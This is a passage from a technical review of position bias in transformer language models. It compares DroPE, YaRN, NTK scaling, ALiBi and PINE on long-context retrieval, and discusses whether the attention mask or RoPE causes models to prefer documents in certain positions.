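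Gelberg and colleagues trained models of half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens. For DroPE, they removed RoPE after 14 billion tokens and used the last 2 billion to readjust the model. Its final prediction error was the same as that of the model that kept RoPE, and lower than that of the model that never had a position encoding. The table gives success rates on three tasks that require finding facts hidden under keys, with inputs twice as long as those in training.

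| Model | Facts for several keys | Fact for one key | All facts for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE slowed with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| RoPE slowed with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| No encoding throughout | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

YaRN and NTK-aware scaling most reduce the speed of the pairs of dimensions that rotate slowest, which keeps their angles within the range seen in training. But heads match content through these pairs, so the change shifts their attention away from distant text. In one test by Gelberg and colleagues, a model with YaRN performed about as well as one whose input was cut to the training length. The YaRN model's prediction error stayed low, but it could not retrieve facts from the part of the text that cutting removes.

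DroPE also works on models that others have trained. Llama 2 7B needed 20 billion more tokens of training, about 1% of the original amount. Its average score on three long-text tasks rose from 20.0 to 26.1, compared with 21.9 for the better of the two scaling methods. Its score on MuSiQue, whose questions need several documents, rose only from 10.4 to 12.9. SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters, found a single hidden fact in 74.9% of trials with DroPE, compared with 48.3% with YaRN. But the SmolLM experiment also added a normalisation step for queries and keys, so removing RoPE may not account for the whole gain.

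These tests measure how well models handle inputs beyond their training length, and they don't vary the answer's position. Removing RoPE also leaves the causal mask in place. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that small networks without a position encoding favoured only the first item, so a DroPE model might prefer the beginning more strongly than the RoPE model it came from.

### Letting documents attend to each other

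*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PINE, which changes both the attention mask and the position numbers, again without training. First, it lets every document attend to every other document, in both directions, while text inside each document still runs from left to right. Then it replaces the order in the prompt with an order computed from content. For each document, and for each token after the documents, it measures attention to the other documents with the position encoding switched off. The documents that receive the most attention get the position numbers closest to that document or token.

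PINE numbers documents by how much the token that begins the answer attends to them, with the most relevant one nearest to the answer. If that token attends most to the second of three documents, then the third, then the first, PINE numbers them as if they stood in the order first, third, second. The calculation doesn't use the prompt's order, so the output is provably the same for every order.

When answering questions from ten documents, Llama 3 70B was 1.2 points more accurate with PINE than its average over positions without it. With twenty documents, it was 2.0 points less accurate. Wang and colleagues suspect that the importance scores become less reliable as the number of documents grows. PINE also made the model take about eight times as long with twenty documents, though their implementation was not optimised for speed, so the delay could shrink.

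The gains were larger when a model had to choose the better of two answers to a reasoning problem. PINE raised accuracy from 78.9% to 87.6% for Llama 3 70B and from 65.3% to 73.4% for Llama 3 8B, compared with the original models on randomly ordered pairs. But those baselines look too low. The original Llama 3 70B scored 87.8% when the correct answer always came first and 80.3% when it always came second, so random order should give about 84%. Compared with the average of the two fixed orders, PINE gained about 3.5 points on the larger model and 0.3 on the smaller one, where its main benefit was giving the same verdict in either order.

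In another attempt to treat documents equally, Ma and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B with an attention layout that puts every document at the same distance from the question and the answer. It scored 51.2% on 50 questions, against 55.2% for ExSD with the question in the same place, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training took about six GPU-hours, compared with under one for ExSD.

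### What a successful fix shows about the cause

PINE's success doesn't prove that the architecture caused the model's preferences. The order of the documents can affect a transformer's output only through the mask or the position encoding, because the other parts treat a token the same way wherever it appears. A preference learned from training data also acts through these two, so blocking both removes the bias whatever caused it.

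Wang and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of the mask and RoPE. They blocked attention between documents in a Llama 3 model but kept RoPE's position numbers. Accuracy fell most when the answer document came early, and was then generally higher for later documents. They conclude that the mask favours distant text and RoPE favours nearby text. The result fits that view, but the model had never been trained with attention blocked this way, and the remaining preference could come from its learned weights as well as from RoPE.

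The compression experiment has a similar weakness. It changed only the distances RoPE encodes, so it shows that they affect Vicuna-7B's answers. Ma and colleagues attribute the tilt to a decay with distance in the base model. But Vicuna-7B has a 4,000-token window, so 3,400-token prompts involve distances that were probably rare in its training, and compression replaces them with more common ones. Qwen2.5-7B also uses RoPE and showed no tilt, so RoPE alone doesn't produce it. The tilt more likely comes from RoPE combined with too little training at long distances.

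Fixes through the data are equally ambiguous, because training can compensate for a bias that began in the architecture, as ExSD seems to do.

The clearest evidence that the encoding matters comes from copying, because Wen and colleagues trained matched models on identical data. Models with RoPE learned to copy at familiar lengths from copying data alone, but only a different encoding let models copy at much longer lengths. If the same holds for documents, shuffling should work best at the lengths it trains on, and changing the encoding should matter most beyond them. Ma and colleagues' final version of Vicuna-7B combines the two approaches at a familiar length. On the test questions, shuffled training alone raised worst-position accuracy by 8.4 points over the original model, and shuffled training with the documents numbered closer together raised it by 11.0.
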